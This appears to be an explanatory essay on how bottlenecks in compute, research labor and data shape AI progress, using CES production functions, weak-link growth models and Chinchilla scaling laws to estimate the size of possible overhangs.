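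So a jump requires a very large discovery, and it is unclear how rare those are. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, treats research as a series of draws from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a new record beats the old one by a given factor is the same however high the old record was. With a shape parameter of α, the chance that a new record is at least a hundred times the old one is 100^(−α). Jones reports that studies of patent values and scientific productivity typically find α between 0.5 and 1.5, which would mean that between one in ten and one in a thousand record-breaking ideas are hundredfold improvements. With α = 5, one of the values in his own simulation, the figure is one in ten billion. Patent values are a poor guide to how much a training method improves efficiency, so this evidence doesn't settle how likely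 a jump is, but it does show that the likelihood depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest.

### Inputs that keep and inputs that perish

A surplus can produce a later gain only if it still exists when the shortage ends. Chips, datasets and known methods remain available, but any time researchers spend with nothing to test, or chips spend with nothing to run, is lost.

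Chips waiting to be installed can be used later, but the computing time they would have provided is lost. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit for computing power, by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of these were running by then, and if it takes two, about 12 million. In the first case, 4 million H100-equivalents were waiting for a data center, and each month of waiting loses about 2.9 billion chip-hours. Stored chips also lose value against new ones, because AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. After three years in storage, a chip does less than half the work of new chips bought for the same money.

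Research labor is a flow of hours, so surplus researchers in a progress function do not build up a stockpile of labor. If a lab employs a hundred idle researchers for three years and then receives its chips, it will progress from that day just as a lab that hires a hundred equally good researchers on the day its chips arrive. Progress depends on the labor available at that point. An AI company whose models do the research can store the models and start more copies when new chips arrive, although the copies also need chips to run.

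Researchers can store some of their work by writing down ideas they can't yet test. Suppose a lab produces 100 proposals a month but has chips to test only 10. After a year, it has a backlog of 1,080. If its testing capacity then rises to 150 a month, it can test 150 proposals a month for nearly 22 months, until the backlog is gone, and 100 a month after that. Without the backlog, it could test only 100 a month throughout. The backlog makes progress up to 50% faster for almost two years, but it doesn't produce a jump on the first day. Testing the most promising proposals first would bring more of the gain forward.

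### A higher level or a steeper slope

Relieving a bottleneck in the capability function can raise capability in one step, because algorithm quality (A), compute and data all go into a training run together. Relieving a bottleneck in the progress function makes A improve faster, but A does not jump when the bottleneck is relieved.

In the simplest case, dA/dt = F, where F is research effort and A starts at 1. With F = 1, A reaches 2 after a year. If new chips triple F to 3 at the start of the year, A reaches 4. The proportional growth rate, F/A, triples when the chips arrive. By the end of the year it has fallen to 75 percent a year, compared with 50 percent without the chips, because each further percentage gain requires more research. The gap in growth rates keeps shrinking, and A approaches three times the level it would otherwise have had.

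How long faster growth lasts depends on φ, the exponent that describes how past discoveries affect new ones. The table gives solutions to dA/dt = A^φ·F for three values of φ.

| φ | A after a year, F = 1 | A after a year, F = 3 | Eventual ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 | no limit |

A permanent increase in effort permanently raises the growth rate only if φ = 1. If φ is smaller, relief causes a burst of faster progress that fades and leaves A permanently higher. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end would see a change of level.

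These results hold research effort constant after the relief. If AI systems supply the labor, a better A also raises later effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates this feedback loop with compute held fixed. In the simulation, full automation of AI research first speeds up software progress by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. With Forethought's median values, the second doubling of software then takes about 3 percent less time than the first. If returns to research are half as large, each doubling at first takes 15 percent longer than the last. Forethought's Speed-up calculator covers the case without a self-sustaining explosion, where automation still speeds up progress, partly because the number and quality of researchers grow faster than before.

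Better algorithms reach users only through new models, so faster growth in A appears as a series of steps in capability. As progress accelerates, new models need to come out more often, and a developer can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. In Forethought's variant with retraining, the pace of progress doubles after about six doublings of software instead of five. Including retraining changes the chance of fitting three or more years of progress into one year by only about one percentage point.

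Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, brought both a jump in capability and faster progress. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI attributes the gains of the full o1 model over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to an algorithmic innovation rather than a large increase in training compute. Using its index of benchmark scores, Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models before and alongside them. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6. At the release date, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at about 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, and within seven months the faster progress had added as much again. The jump is less certain than the faster progress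 because the 90 percent prediction intervals around the lines overlap by several points at the release date.

One likely reason for the steeper slope is that the new method could expand using compute that already existed. Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored about as well as o1, used roughly 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in that stage. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. OpenAI then used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1 and released it only four months later. At that pace, with the largest runs themselves growing fourfold a year, the reinforcement-learning stage would have closed a gap that large in about eleven months. Epoch AI expected compute for the stage to grow only as fast as total training compute after that, and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow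 as well. Through June 2026, however, the record scores on the index still followed a straight line. Other improvements may have made up for slower growth in compute, or the stage may have had more room to grow than Epoch AI assumed.

### Why substitution is easier in the long run

An overhang can also shrink before the shortage eases, because people learn to get by with less of the scarce input. Economists often find that capital and labor replace each other poorly within a year or two and much more easily over decades. *Substitution versus Fixed Production Coefficients in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Johansen, 1959) offered one explanation. A firm adding capacity can choose among many combinations of labor and machinery, but once installed, a machine needs a constant amount of labor for the rest of its life. Economists call such models "putty-clay", since capital is soft like putty before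 installation and hard like baked clay afterwards.

Suppose that machines last 20 years, that a firm replaces a twentieth of them each year, and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, is 1 for new machines. If labor becomes twice as expensive relative to capital, each new machine uses half as much labor as the old ones. After one year, the firm's labor per machine has fallen by only 2.5 percent, and an estimate of σ from that year would be 0.04. The estimate would be about 0.4 after ten years and 1 after twenty. If machines lasted four years, it would be 0.19 after the first year. In *Putty-Clay and Investment*, Gilchrist and Williams (2000) find that this low short-run substitutability ties changes in employment and output closely to changes in productive capacity.

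In Jones's explanation, each production method works well only near one ratio of inputs, but a firm can switch methods when the ratio changes. For example, a lab with 1 unit of chips, x, and 100 units of researchers, z, whose current method yields min(x, z), produces 1 unit of output and leaves 99 units of labor idle. If it finds a method that gets ten times as much output from each chip but needs ten times as much labor per unit of output, its output rises to min(10x, z/10) = 10 with no additional chips. If the lab can find a method for every ratio, with the same trade-off between chips and labor, its output is the square root of x × z, which is Cobb-Douglas even though each method is Leontief.

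After the switch, extra chips don't raise output immediately. Under the old method, increasing chips from 1 to 10 would have raised output from 1 to 10. The new method yields min(100, 10), which is still 10, so the lab gains nothing from the additional chips until it changes its method again, which raises output to 31.6. Adapting to the shortage had already given the lab much of the gain that relief would otherwise have brought.

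Whether suitable methods exist depends on how ideas are distributed. Jones assumes that a method's productivity per unit of labor follows a Pareto distribution with shape α, and that its productivity per unit of capital follows a Pareto distribution with shape β. A method produces at least y only if both productivities are high enough, and the probability of that is proportional to K^β L^α y^(−(α+β)), where K is capital and L is labor. Doubling capital multiplies this probability by 2^β, so y can rise by a factor of 2^(β/(α+β)) with the probability unchanged. The best output a firm can expect is therefore Cobb-Douglas, with an exponent of β/(α+β) on capital. Jones also simulated methods with ρ = −1, which is an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, using parameter values for which the theory predicts a capital exponent of one third. A regression on 1,000 simulated points gave 0.325.

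The result fails if there are few ideas for using inputs in extreme ratios, and searching for such ideas takes time. In *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2015), the cost of switching technology makes capital and labor complements in the short run, while the range of available technologies sets the long-run elasticity. So it matters how fast an AI lab could reorganize, and Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks. An overhang requires the scarce input to grow faster than researchers can change their methods.

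Buying more of the scarce input also reduces slack. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this and part of a second site cost up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 probably added less than a third. A single company can get such an increase almost at once because someone else gives up the chips, but the world as a whole has to build them.

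### Effort today and ideas tomorrow

The long-run elasticity still describes how a given quantity of inputs combines. CES is a static formula in the same way: it gives the research effort that this year's chips and researchers produce together, with no link from this year's discoveries to next year's inputs. If compute limits effort this year, progress over the next five years can still speed up, because better algorithms may let the same chips do more. Answering the question over time requires placing the CES function inside the progress function and letting better algorithms raise the usefulness of both inputs:

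dA/dt = θ A^φ F(A^m K, A^n L)^λ

K and L are again research compute and research labor. The exponents m and n are the percentages by which a 1% increase in A raises the useful work of each chip and each researcher, respectively. A static CES model sets both exponents to zero.

If m = n, constant returns let us factor A^m out of F, which gives A^m·F(K, L). The proportional growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(φ−1+λm), so progress accelerates whenever λm > 1−φ. The substitution parameter ρ affects how fast progress is at the start, but not whether it accelerates.

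If m and n differ and ρ is negative, the input that improves more slowly eventually limits effort, so the smaller exponent replaces m in the condition. Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75, with labor improving in proportion to A (n = 1) and compute not improving (m = 0). Its simulation uses a Cobb-Douglas F with equal exponents, so λ times the average of m and n is 0.3. This exceeds 1−φ = 0.25, so progress accelerates at first. With any negative ρ and the same other values, the smaller exponent is zero and progress eventually slows down. Progress would instead accelerate if m were above about 0.42, meaning that each doubling of algorithm quality let the same chips do at least a third more useful experimental work. Forethought chose its values for the Cobb-Douglas case, so this threshold is only a rough guide when ρ is negative.

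## How large can the release be when many inputs are needed?

Training a better AI model takes chips, data, engineers and electricity, among other things. If one of them is scarce and its supply grows, output rises only until another runs short.

The Leontief form extends directly to many inputs:

Y = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

We can measure each input by the output it could support if nothing else ran short. Suppose a lab's chips support 1 unit of output, its data 3, its engineers 20 and its electricity 100, so that output is 1. If its chips increase a hundredfold, output rises only to 3, because data is now the limit. Increasing only the scarcest input can therefore multiply output by at most the ratio of the second-scarcest input to the scarcest, however abundant the others are. If chips and data were equally scarce, that ratio would be 1, and more of either alone would add nothing.

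With equal weights on n inputs, the CES function is

Y = [(x₁^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

The table shows the lab's inputs being raised to 100 one after another, starting with the scarcest, with the gain from each increase in brackets.

| Form | Output at the start | Chips at 100 | Data at 100 too | Engineers at 100 too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 1 | 3 (3) | 20 (6.7) | 100 (5) |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 2.9 | 9.9 (3.5) | 50 (5) | 100 (2) |
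| Cobb-Douglas | 8.8 | 27.8 (3.2) | 66.9 (2.4) | 100 (1.5) |

Under Leontief, a hundredfold gain arrives in three releases, and the smallest comes from chips. That gain is nearly the same in all three rows, but without the surpluses, the effect of more chips would have depended on the production function. If every input had supported only 1 unit of output, a hundredfold increase in chips would have multiplied output by 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas and by 1.3 with ρ = −1, and would not have changed it under Leontief.

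With ρ = −1, relieving the chip constraint multiplies output by 3.45, slightly above the Leontief limit of 3. When ρ is negative, relieving an input with output elasticity s can multiply output by at most (1−s)^(1/ρ). This is the many-input version of the ceiling set by a fixed input. For the lab's chips, s is 0.72 and the limit is 3.54.

With more inputs, a given gap between the scarcest and the most abundant splits into more steps. Under Leontief, a hundredfold gap closes in steps that average 4.6-fold with four inputs and 1.6-fold with eleven. A big jump requires one input to lag far behind all the others.

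### Steps done one after another

Suppose a research project takes ten days: one to design an experiment, five to write the code, three to run it and one to analyze the results. If the steps follow one another, their times add up. Let wᵢ be the share of the original time that step i took, and vᵢ its speed relative to then. The rate at which the team finishes projects, relative to its original rate, is

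Y = 1 / (w₁/v₁ + w₂/v₂ + … + wₙ/vₙ)

This is a CES function of the steps' speeds with ρ = −1, and therefore σ = 1/2.

Computer scientists know the result as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program they can share. If a fraction p of the work runs k times as fast, the whole job runs 1/(1−p+p/k) times as fast. However large k is, this speedup cannot exceed 1/(1−p). Coding is half of the ten-day project, so even instant coding can only double the team's output.

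Because ρ is negative, instant coding also builds up an overhang. Instant experiments would cut the original project from ten days to seven, a 1.4-fold speedup. Once coding is instant, instant experiments would cut the project from five days to two, a 2.5-fold speedup.

The value ρ = −1 fits a team that takes one project at a time from start to finish and uses time saved on one step for the others. If separate teams handle the steps and pass projects along like an assembly line, the slowest step limits output and the speeds combine in the Leontief form. Instant coding then raises output from one project every five days to one every three, a factor of 1.7, because running experiments becomes the slowest step.

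### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but σ between tasks is below 1. Firms automate a task once machines do it more cheaply. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks weak links because the scarcest ones limit total output.

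If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the limit (1−s)^(1/ρ) written in terms of σ, and at σ = 1/2 it equals Amdahl's 1/(1−s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so at σ = 1/2 infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 2 percent. For all cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti assume a cost share of one third. Infinite productivity in cognitive work would then multiply output by 3.4 at σ = 3/4, raise it by half at σ = 1/2, and raise it by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer.

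These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed, although automation would free many workers for those tasks. If the displaced workers doubled the labor available for the remaining human tasks, the same method would give a gain of nearly 50% at σ = 0.3. How far workers can move between tasks is uncertain. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI's effects on the economy, covers two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labor force for good.

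Tadepalli assumes that researchers do move. If AI can perform a share α of research tasks, L human researchers can concentrate on the rest, and research output cannot exceed

L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

however much compute runs the automated researchers. At σ = 0.61, the value he uses in his estimates, this ceiling is about 6 times what the humans could produce alone when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do nine tenths. Getting close to the ceiling takes an enormous supply of AI labor. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks but supplies only nine times as much work as the humans, output is 10 times the human level.

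### Many small releases and a late surge

Automating tasks one at a time usually produces no jump in output. A firm switches a task to machines when they become as cheap as people, so the switch initially saves nothing. Jones and Tonetti prove that such smooth automation adds no productivity growth by itself. The gain comes later, as the machines keep improving at the task while people hardly do. But if the first machine that can do a task is already much cheaper than people, output jumps by as much as the other tasks allow.

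Historical evidence suggests that improving machines matters most when they also take on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking on new tasks, US private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labor and capital do not explain. At σ = 0.1 the figure is 57 percent. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each year, a method they call heroic. The share of income that goes to computers is more direct evidence for σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti report that it fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, while computing power grew enormously. If computers and other inputs were gross substitutes, the share should have risen.

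Jones and Tonetti simulate what happens as the last tasks are automated in an economy where automation and the discovery of ideas speed each other up. They compare three assumptions: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

In one simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in US private business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and the three paths look the same for 75 years. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always keep some essential tasks. If they do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year,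 the rate at which people improve.

Jones and Tonetti conclude that growth explodes only when the last weak links are automated. In their simulations, growth does surge late, but it builds over decades and is near 10 percent long before the explosion. At the computer industry's pace, the human share shrinks fast enough that growth explodes even if the share only approaches zero.

Whether growth explodes depends on small changes in the assumptions. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback between ideas and automation in a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and otherwise settles at a constant rate. In the private-business simulation of March 2026, with σ = 0.3, Φ is 0.95 and growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, with σ = 0.5 and somewhat faster machines, Φ was 1.40 and growth exploded.

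In the model's "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than the scenario assumes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, holds that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits but bring the risks sooner, since an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link.

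Other models also allow an explosion while bottlenecks remain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which this can happen if task automation advances fast enough. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some research tasks, and progress keeps accelerating only if two rates of return both exceed 1. These are the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the same number for the supply of AI labor. He estimates 3.45 for the ceiling and 1.07 for AI labor, with wide uncertainty, and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of his simulations. In 80 percent of them, AI labor has the lower return, so the tasks that only people can do are usually not the tighter constraint. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which could be another bottleneck.

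### Why a smooth total can hide bottlenecks

An industry can appear to substitute one input for another even if none of its firms can. Suppose balanced firms need 2 hours of labor and 2 hours of chip time per unit of output, while labor-heavy firms need 4 hours of labor and 1 hour of chip time. With 200 hours of each input, the industry produces 100 units, all in balanced firms. If labor doubles to 400 hours, a balanced firm with the same chip time as before has no use for the extra labor, but the industry can still produce about 133 units by moving some of both inputs to labor-heavy firms. With 800 hours of labor it produces 200 units, all in labor-heavy firms, and labor beyond that doesn't increase output.

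Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that if firms have fixed input requirements and those requirements follow a Pareto distribution, the industry's total output is a Cobb-Douglas function of its inputs. David Levhari showed in 1968 that a different distribution gives the CES form. In both results, substitution comes entirely from changes in how much each firm produces, so no firm has to change its method.

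Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps to produce each unit of output. It can give AI several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and have a worker check only the final result. Longer chains require fewer checks but fail more often, because every step has to succeed. When checking AI's work becomes cheaper relative to manual work, more firms find AI worthwhile. Under additional assumptions, including that all firms organize their work in the same way, total output is a CES function with σ below 1. The exact σ depends on how firms differ in their ability to use AI, so the fixed proportions inside a firm do not determine it.

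An economist who sees only total inputs and outputs also cannot tell how each firm arranges its steps. In one of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If good and bad steps alternate, using AI never saves time, and the work takes 28 units of a worker's time. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both with only one check at the end, and the work takes about 24 units.

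Improvements in AI also bring uneven gains within a firm. In another example, an easy step and a hard step together take 14 units of time by hand. AI quality runs from 0 to 1, and the firm doesn't use AI below 0.5. As quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easy step and the time falls to about 10. As quality rises from there to 1, the firm chains both steps and the time falls to 4. The time starts to fall much faster when the firm begins chaining, though it never drops suddenly. If firms reach this point at different levels of AI quality, gains across the economy will look smoother than those in any one firm.

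Existing data suggest that most firms are still at an early stage. Across US occupations, Demirer and colleagues find that the steps AI does come in runs averaging 1.45, which is short but longer than chance would produce. They used a language model to infer the order of the steps, though runs were also longer than chance in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

An estimate of σ for AI research based on industry totals can't show whether a particular lab has idle chips or idle researchers. A lab with fixed methods could gain a lot from relieving its shortage, even if the industry as a whole seems to substitute easily between the two.

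### Different elasticities for different pairs

A plain CES function gives every pair of inputs the same σ. Economists relax this with a nested CES function, in which some inputs first combine with one another and the result then combines with the rest. With three inputs x, h and z, for example,

S = [b h^τ + (1−b) z^τ]^(1/τ)

Y = [a x^ρ + (1−a) S^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ (tau) sets how easily h and z can replace each other, and ρ sets how easily the two together can replace x. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses nested functions in its model of AI research.

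*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) proposes a nested function for the whole economy. Its premise, taken from physics, is that making anything requires physical action and instructions for it. Hardware, which includes machines, computer chips and physical labor, supplies the action. Software, which includes human thinking as well as computer programs and AI, supplies the instructions. A machine can replace a worker's muscles, and a program can replace a worker's thinking, so the inputs within each group are substitutes. Hardware and software are complements because production needs both. How strictly they complement each other depends on whether producers can choose among methods, as in Jones's 2004 model.

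Whether an overhang exists then depends on which input is scarce. Suppose software is the sum of human and AI thinking, and it combines with hardware at ρ = −0.4 and equal weights. Without AI, and with hardware and software both at 1, ten times as many human thinkers or ten times as much hardware raises output 2.4-fold. After AI has increased total software to 100, ten times as many human thinkers raise output by about 1 percent, while ten times as much hardware raises it 6.2-fold.

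Growiec and colleagues find that software as a whole grew faster than hardware in the United States from 1968 to 2019. If the two are gross complements, this should have made additional hardware more valuable. They expect AI eventually to do all the thinking in production. Because programs cost almost nothing to copy, the supply of software would then grow in line with compute, and they expect economic growth to speed up by an order of magnitude.

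Epoch AI's GATE model adds an input that investment cannot increase, a fixed factor such as land or natural resources. The model first combines the tasks that people or AI perform into a single labor input, then combines labor with capital and the fixed factor. AI can relieve a labor shortage and investment can supply more capital, but the fixed factor may then become the next bottleneck.

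## How do model size and data combine when a language model is trained?

One of the most closely measured capability functions relates a language model's size and training data to how well it predicts text. Size, N, is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Data, D, is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes during training. The output is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

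Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results to the formula

Loss = E + c_N/N^α + c_D/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The term c_N/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and c_D/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss. The published constants were E = 1.69, c_N = 406, c_D = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model trained to test its conclusions.

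The form of the law has held up better than its constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colors of points in a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early because the Chinchilla team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The original constants implied that a lab should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

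### How close the law is to a CES function

Suppose the two exponents are equal. Let Q be the reducible loss raised to the power −1/α, so that Q rises as the loss falls. Then

Q = [c_N N^(−α) + c_D D^(−α)]^(−1/α)

This is the CES formula with ρ = −α, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1+α). The weights don't add up to 1, but a suitable choice of units would fix that.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) derives σ for unequal exponents as well. 1/σ is a weighted average of 1+α and 1+β, so σ always lies between 1/(1+α) and 1/(1+β). With the original constants, these bounds are 0.75 and 0.78. σ is near 0.78 when the model is too small for its data and near 0.75 when there is too little data for the model. Model size and data are therefore gross complements, the case in which a surplus of one creates an overhang.

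Newer work has found faults in the additive form. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that flexible statistical methods fit the original Chinchilla runs better, although they imply nearly the same optimal split of compute between model size and data. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a more complicated law called Farseer. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), which fits 117 training runs on computer code, Farseer has an average error of 0.82 percent, compared with 1.03 percent for the Chinchilla law.

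The fault that matters most for overhangs appears when size and data are far out of balance. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, find that the Chinchilla law's errors grow toward those extremes. They correct this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

Loss = E + (c_N/N^α + c_D/D^β)^k

When the parameter k equals 1, the new law is the Chinchilla law, under which a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text it is trained on. When k is below 1, increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two separate reductions. The fitted values of k were 0.41 and 0.31 on the two main sets of runs. On code and on the original Chinchilla runs, however, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the new law did about as well as the Chinchilla law.

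The power k only rescales the output, so σ still depends only on α and β, although these exponents change when k is free. The table applies the formula for σ to several fits, including a fit to small models from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) and a fit to three recent model families whose exponents Hao and Merrill list.

| Fit | α (size) | β (data) | σ |
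|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.75–0.78 |
| Corrected Chinchilla fit, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Code, 2025 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.67–0.77 |
| Small models, 2026 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Three model families, 2026 | 0.18–0.25 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Farseer's runs, with k free, 2026 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.72–0.76 |
| Meta's own runs, with k free, 2026 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.61 |

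Every estimate of the elasticity of substitution between model size and data is below 1, but how far below is less certain. Meta's training runs suggest that the two inputs may be harder to substitute for each other than the Chinchilla law implies.

### A larger model first, then more data

Suppose a model's size and data terms are equal, as they nearly were for Chinchilla (0.081 and 0.075 under the corrected fit). If a lab makes the model a hundred times larger but trains it on the same text, then with the original exponents the size term falls by 79 percent and the data term doesn't change, so the reducible loss falls by 40 percent. Increasing model size alone could never cut the reducible loss by more than half, because the data term would remain.

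If the lab then finds ten times as much text, the remaining reducible loss falls by 39 percent. The overhang is the difference between this cut and the 24 percent cut that the same text would have produced without the larger model.

For comparison, the table applies the same two exponents to the other production functions. In the Leontief row, the loss depends only on the larger of the two terms, and in the Cobb-Douglas row, it depends on their product.

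| Form | Model 100 times larger | Then 10 times the data | 10 times the data, without the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Chinchilla law | 40% | 39% | 24% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 54% | 28% | 28% |

Hao and Merrill replace the Chinchilla law with a Leontief function in their model of an AI company's spending, and consider this a reasonable approximation. It is a poor approximation for estimating an overhang, because it assumes that the larger model gains nothing until the data arrive, whereas under the Chinchilla law the lab gets a 40 percent cut right away.

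The overhang is larger in some of the newer fits. With the corrected exponents, ten times the data yields a gain of 28 percent for the smaller model and 47 percent for the larger one. With the exponents and k from Meta's own runs, the gains are 14 and 34 percent.

### Where compute enters

Compute does not appear in the Chinchilla law, but it limits both inputs. Training on one token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A training run therefore uses about

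C = 6ND

operations. Chinchilla read 1.4 trillion tokens, so its run took about 6 × 10²³. In the example, the hundredfold larger model needs a hundred times the compute, and training it on ten times the data needs ten times more again.

With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can only enlarge its model by training it on less text. The best split has the number of parameters N growing as C^(β/(α+β)) and the number of training tokens D as C^(α/(α+β)), where C is compute. Because α and β are similar, both grow roughly as the square root of compute. Before Chinchilla, many labs put most of their additional compute into model size. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, but under the corrected fit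 Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 14 percent lower, because Gopher had too many parameters for its data.

A lab with too little text can still use extra compute to train a larger model. A lab with too little compute gains nothing from more text of the same quality, because training on it would mean shrinking the model too far, though the lab can use the surplus to select better text. To use ten times as much text well, it needs a model about ten times larger, and therefore about a hundred times the compute. In the example, a hundred times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 40 percent when the text is fixed and by 51 percent when the lab can get as much new text as it wants.

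### Reading the same text again

The gap between 40 and 51 percent is based on the model reading each token once. A lab with spare compute can also train on the same text several times, and each full pass over the data is called an epoch.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models to measure how much repeating the training data helps. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They replaced D, the amount of training data in the Chinchilla law, with an effective amount that grows more slowly with each epoch, or pass through the data. Under their formula, four epochs are equivalent to one epoch on about 3.7 times as much unique data, and sixteen epochs to one on about 10.5 times as much.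 The limit is about 16 times, however many epochs are used.

Repetition therefore uses up much of the overhang. Under this formula, the lab in the example with a hundred times the compute does best by training a model 14 times larger for about seven epochs. This cuts its reducible loss by 49 percent, close to the 51 percent it would get from fresh text. Ten times as much fresh text would then cut the remaining reducible loss by only 3 percent at the same compute. The cut would be 19 percent if the lab had instead made one pass with a model a hundred times larger. These figures leave out a similar discount that Muennighoff and colleagues apply to oversized models, so they are somewhat too favorable to repetition.

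More recent experiments found tighter limits on the value of repeated data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, and the value fell after that. For models that read up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, repeated tokens were worth on average half a fresh token after four or five epochs. For models that read 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

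They also found that repeating text can make a model worse, which the 2023 formula does not allow. In about a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison, the model ended with a higher loss than if it had trained on the text only once. With half a billion tokens of unique text, they predict the lowest loss from a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. That run uses about forty times the compute of the best single pass, and any further compute would raise the loss. By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results on 100 million tokens with about 7,000 times the compute of a single pass.

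Part of this disagreement probably comes from training methods. Repetition does harm when a model starts to memorize its text, and regularization, a group of techniques that discourage memorizing, allows more repetition before that happens. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that their version, which hides random parts of the text during training, is worth about as much as having 1.3 times the unique data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trains several regularized models separately and combines their predictions. With 200 million tokens and unlimited compute, this matches a standard method that has 5.17 times as much data. A single model an eighth of the group's size can then learn from the group and keep 83 percent of the benefit of combining.

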